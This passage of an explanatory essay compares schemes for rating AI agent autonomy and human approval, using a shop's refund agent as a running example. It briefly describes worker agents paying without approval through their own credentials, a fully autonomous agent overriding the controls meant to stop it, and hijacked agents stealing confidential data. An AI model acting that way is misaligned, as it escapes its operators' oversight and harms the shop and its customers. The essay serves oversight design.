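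Banning the agent from issuing refunds without approval can take a lot of staff time. If the shop handles 1,000 refunds a week and a proper check takes two minutes, checking them all takes 33 hours. If 800 of them are below €50 and the agent issues those without approval, checking the other 200 takes less than 7 hours.

People also make their own exceptions when the permitted route is too slow, as Claude Code users did by granting very broad standing permissions. Osmani calls it "permission laundering" when people who are tired of approving requests give an agent far wider access than its task needs. A level for bounded autonomy lets a manager offer them an authorised alternative with a limit, a log and an end date. This benefit is plausible but unmeasured, and some people would probably switch approval off anyway.

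Zheng and colleagues wanted few enough levels that lawyers, risk staff and engineers would apply them in the same way. They chose five for ExxonMobil but accept that other organisations may need more or fewer. One way to choose is to keep a level only if it changes a control, such as the agent's credentials, who must consent or what the software records. By that test, most organisations need three working levels: observe-only, human approval and bounded autonomy. A separate level for agents that recommend actions changes no credentials, but it helps if an organisation wants clerks to read a file before they see the agent's answer.

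### The Pentagon's advisers and the problem of milestones

In its 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, concluded that defining levels of autonomy was not useful. The board had seen the armed services spend time and money on competing definitions and on development plans that treated the levels as milestones. In later slides, it recommended that the department "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy".

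The board gave two reasons. First, Sheridan had meant his levels to describe how a person and a machine share work at a given moment, not to mark stages of technical progress. Second, a mission consists of many functions that change over time and often run at once, and the person and machine can share each one differently. A drone might follow its route on its own while an operator chooses every target, so the drone has no single level. The board also warned that developers who build toward a level concentrate on the machine and neglect the displays that show operators what it is doing.

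It proposed examining a design from three sides instead: the decisions people at each rank have to make, the phases of the mission, and trade-offs such as the one between following a plan efficiently and noticing that the plan no longer fits.

The first objection is weaker against levels that record permission. A shop that requires approval for payments isn't predicting that its agent will one day make payments without it. Setting a level for each kind of action largely answers the second objection. In NASA slides responding to the board, Shively suggests that people move between levels as the situation requires instead of fixing one in advance. But the warning about milestones still applies to promotion schemes, because teams may treat the top level as a goal. Osmani describes teams that treat a high level as a status symbol and give agents more freedom than their checks can support.

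### Capable machines under close control

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) supported the board's advice and added other objections. It distinguishes self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. Because failure would have been so costly, a large team of engineers directed them closely. The opposite mistake is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. A single number can't distinguish these cases, which is why ExxonMobil rates capability and permission separately.

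Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that levels don't always have a clear order. For example, it is hard to say whether an agent that reads every customer's file unsupervised is more autonomous than one that sends a single approved email. The order is clear only if the scale measures just what a person can still do about a particular action. Approval leaves that person the most power, a veto window leaves less, and a notice afterward leaves the least. The order becomes doubtful when a scale also ranks how broad a task is, who starts it or whether the agent may delegate, as several agent scales do near the top.

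They also object that levels give designers too little guidance, which is harder to answer. "Human approval" doesn't specify what the shop should show the clerk, although the display strongly affects how many unsafe requests people approve.

### Whether levels predict how people perform

Researchers who study how people work with machines had hoped that levels would also predict human performance. David Kaber questioned the evidence for this in a 2018 journal article. In one of the replies in the same issue, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning write that Kaber acknowledged conflicting experimental results. He still wanted to keep levels and describe their effects in more detail, partly because designers had nothing better.

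Jamieson and Skraaning are willing to drop levels altogether. They re-examined the 18 studies that Onnasch and colleagues combined in 2014 and found that only four included anyone other than students. In those four, most of the correlations between the degree of automation and people's performance, workload or awareness were zero. In their own simulator study of licensed nuclear plant operators, more automation did not change routine performance, and the operators' awareness of the situation improved.

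This weakens the earlier finding that people cope worse with failures when a system chooses the action, but Jamieson and Skraaning accept that such predictions may hold for simple work. Approving refunds is closer to a laboratory task than running a reactor is, so the finding may still apply to it.

Several airlines wrote policies that defined levels of automation as a strict hierarchy. They found that pilots select the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features independently, in combinations that fit no hierarchy, so they changed the policies to let pilots choose the right combination for the situation. An organization that uses AI agents can copy this only in part, because a trained pilot is in the cockpit to choose, while an agent may be working when nobody is watching.

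Mica Endsley took a middle position. She considers levels useful, but only as one variable in a wider model that also covers the display and how people and machines interact, according to Kaber's summary in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019). In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley has designers choose a level for each function and change it as needs change. Her *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes a conundrum in which operators know less about what is happening, and are less likely to be able to take over, as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable. Wickens's *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) also defends levels and argues that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can address some of Kaber's concerns. By 2019 Kaber was recommending levels for the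 first stage of design, followed by more detailed methods.

The evidence on AI agents fits Endsley's view. Reviewers in the approval experiments all worked at much the same autonomy level, yet the share of bad actions they stopped varied widely. How well they decided depended on the task, the display and how rare bad actions were, while the level determined only who made the decision.

### Control and automation as separate axes

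Shneiderman argues that more automation need not mean less human control. He puts the two on separate axes and says designers should aim for a high degree of both. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer chooses the picture, sees the result and can override the settings.

The refund agent could work similarly. Suppose the shop holds each refund for four hours instead of requiring approval, and gives the clerk a screen that groups pending refunds by reason and lets the clerk cancel a whole group at once. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this change moves the agent up a level and reduces the clerk's power. In practice the clerk may control refunds better, because a faulty courier code that produced 300 claims is easier to spot in a group than in 300 separate requests.

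A second axis can show that a system is easier to control overall, but whatever the display shows, the shop still needs a rule for whether any single payment can go out without the clerk's consent.

Osmani makes a different distinction, between agency (how far one agent may go by itself) and orchestration (how many agents run and who coordinates them). An agent with low agency suggests an action and waits, while one with high agency pursues a goal and returns with evidence. Orchestration ranges from a person running one agent to a managing agent that turns a list of work into tasks for other agents, with people stepping in when something fails.

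Osmani then combines both axes into a single ladder of six levels. Levels 0 to 3 give one agent more freedom, and levels 4 and 5 add more agents. This order assumes that people learn to trust one agent before they run many. His advice to move along only one axis at a time is sounder than the ladder, because each axis brings different failures. An agent on a long run may drift from its goal, while agents working in parallel may duplicate decisions or overwrite one another's work.

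Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy as one of five dimensions, alongside how a system interacts with its environment, learns, pursues goals and stays consistent over time. These dimensions help researchers compare agents, but an organization deploying agents has little use for any it can't use to set permissions.

### Scoring autonomy from code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried to score several dimensions without running the agent. They inspected the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for agents. Three researchers rated each application low, middle or high on five attributes. The table shows how many applications got the highest-autonomy rating and how well the raters agreed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

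| Attribute | Highest-autonomy rating | Applications with that rating | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Can run any code | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Reaches both the internet and the local machine | 7 | 0.60 |
| Coordination of agents | Agents interact with no set end | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | Agents never consult the user | 7 | 0.65 |
| Visibility | No logs | 0 | 0.47 |

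Inspection takes little effort and avoids the danger of running an unsafe agent. It can also reveal a setting that an operator has overlooked. In AutoGen, for example, an agent set to "always" seek human input may continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply.

The raters agreed least about what an agent could do, partly because developers can add their own tools. This also matters for the two-level scheme, whose one boundary depends on identifying consequential actions. But the sample of ten is small, and an organization that knows its own tools should find it easier to judge what its agents can do than outsiders reading code would.

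Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't show how an agent and its user interact in practice. Cihon and colleagues accept this limit and give the example of two agents, one that asks for approval after every mouse click and another that asks only after trying several ways to find information. Which is more autonomous may depend on the kinds of action that need approval.

A single rating can describe a group of agents badly, as two of the ten applications show. In both Dream Team and GraphRAG, one sub-agent needs a person and the others work without one. Yet the researchers rated Dream Team as never consulting its user and GraphRAG as always consulting its user.

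### An agent that directs ten others

Suppose the shop has to recall a lamp that 4,000 customers bought. One agent plans the work, writes the subtasks and assigns them to ten others, which match orders, work out refunds and email customers. A clerk must approve every payment.

The managing agent's handling of payments puts it at level 2 on AI-GRACE, A2 on Shajari's trading scale and level 1 on Osmani's ladder, but the way it runs the work could put it at level 4, A4 and level 5. An assessor who records only the lower levels leaves out that ten agents may be sending unapproved emails, while recording only the higher levels leaves out that no money can be paid out without a clerk.

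The approval rule may also miss some payments. If it applies only to the managing agent's payment tool, a worker agent with its own credentials could pay without asking. Requiring every worker to seek its user's approval might not help, because Feng and colleagues count an AI agent as a user if it issued the request. A worker that asks the managing agent for approval would then be at L4, the approver level, even though no person had seen the payment.

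Zheng and colleagues avoid part of this problem by rating the whole system. Each sub-agent in ExxonMobil's drilling-data system is rated C3 for capability, but the system is rated C4 because its supervisor combines them to find, diagnose and repair a gap. The software also passes the user's identity through the supervisor to each tool, caps the number of loops and keeps a log that nobody can alter. The shop could likewise rate the whole group's permission by the most consequential thing any member can do alone.

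Even then, one number would leave out most of what the shop needs to decide:

| Question | The shop's setting for the recall |
|---|---|
| Who agrees to a payment? | A clerk, each time |
| Who agrees to a message? | A manager approves the recall email once; a clerk approves any other text |
| Which subtasks may the agent create? | Only those needed for this recall |
| How many agents may run? | Ten workers, which can't create more |
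| What may a worker do? | Read the recalled orders and draft refunds, with no payment credentials |

The shop could change any of these settings without changing the others. It might start with the first, since 4,000 payments at two minutes each would take a clerk 133 hours. It would probably be better to have a person check the recall list and refund amount once, and have software block any payment that doesn't match. That would move payments to bounded autonomy and leave the rest of the table unchanged.

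### The argument against fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much of a program the model controls, and argues that agents at the top level should not be developed. At the bottom level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At the next three levels, the model chooses between paths, then selects tools, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top level, it writes and runs new code. The paper defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can do this beyond predefined constraints.

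Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on the errors that language models make at every level of autonomy. When a model only produces text, a person can ignore a mistake. When an agent takes several steps, one mistake leads to others, and when it can write its own code without limits, nothing limits the consequences. Such an agent could also override the controls meant to stop it. Harms can build on one another, as when an attacker hijacks an agent, steals confidential information and uses it to find more victims. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that agents under some human control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

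They reached this view by reviewing products, surveys, case studies and earlier research, and did not measure harm at each level. They also acknowledge that agents become more helpful as they need less guidance.

Their definition of full autonomy covers different agents from those a payment policy would need to restrict. A coding agent that writes and runs programs inside a secure sandbox isn't fully autonomous, because the sandbox constrains it. A refund agent that pays every claim without asking for approval isn't fully autonomous either, because its set of tools is fixed, yet it could bankrupt the shop.

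The most serious challenge is to the claim that risk rises as people give up control. Feng and colleagues point out that human involvement can make results worse when the material is too complex for the user to understand. If a company's reviewers miss as many dangerous commands as Anthropic's testers did, replacing them with an automated check would probably reduce harm, even though it gives up human control.

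This challenge refutes the general rule, but the ban still stands. The automated check is a predefined constraint, and so is the closed environment in which Feng and colleagues think full autonomy might be justified. Neither example supports building an agent that can exceed every limit its operators set. A company could therefore keep the top level on its scale to name what it forbids, provided it defines that level as having no enforced limits rather than merely no person involved.
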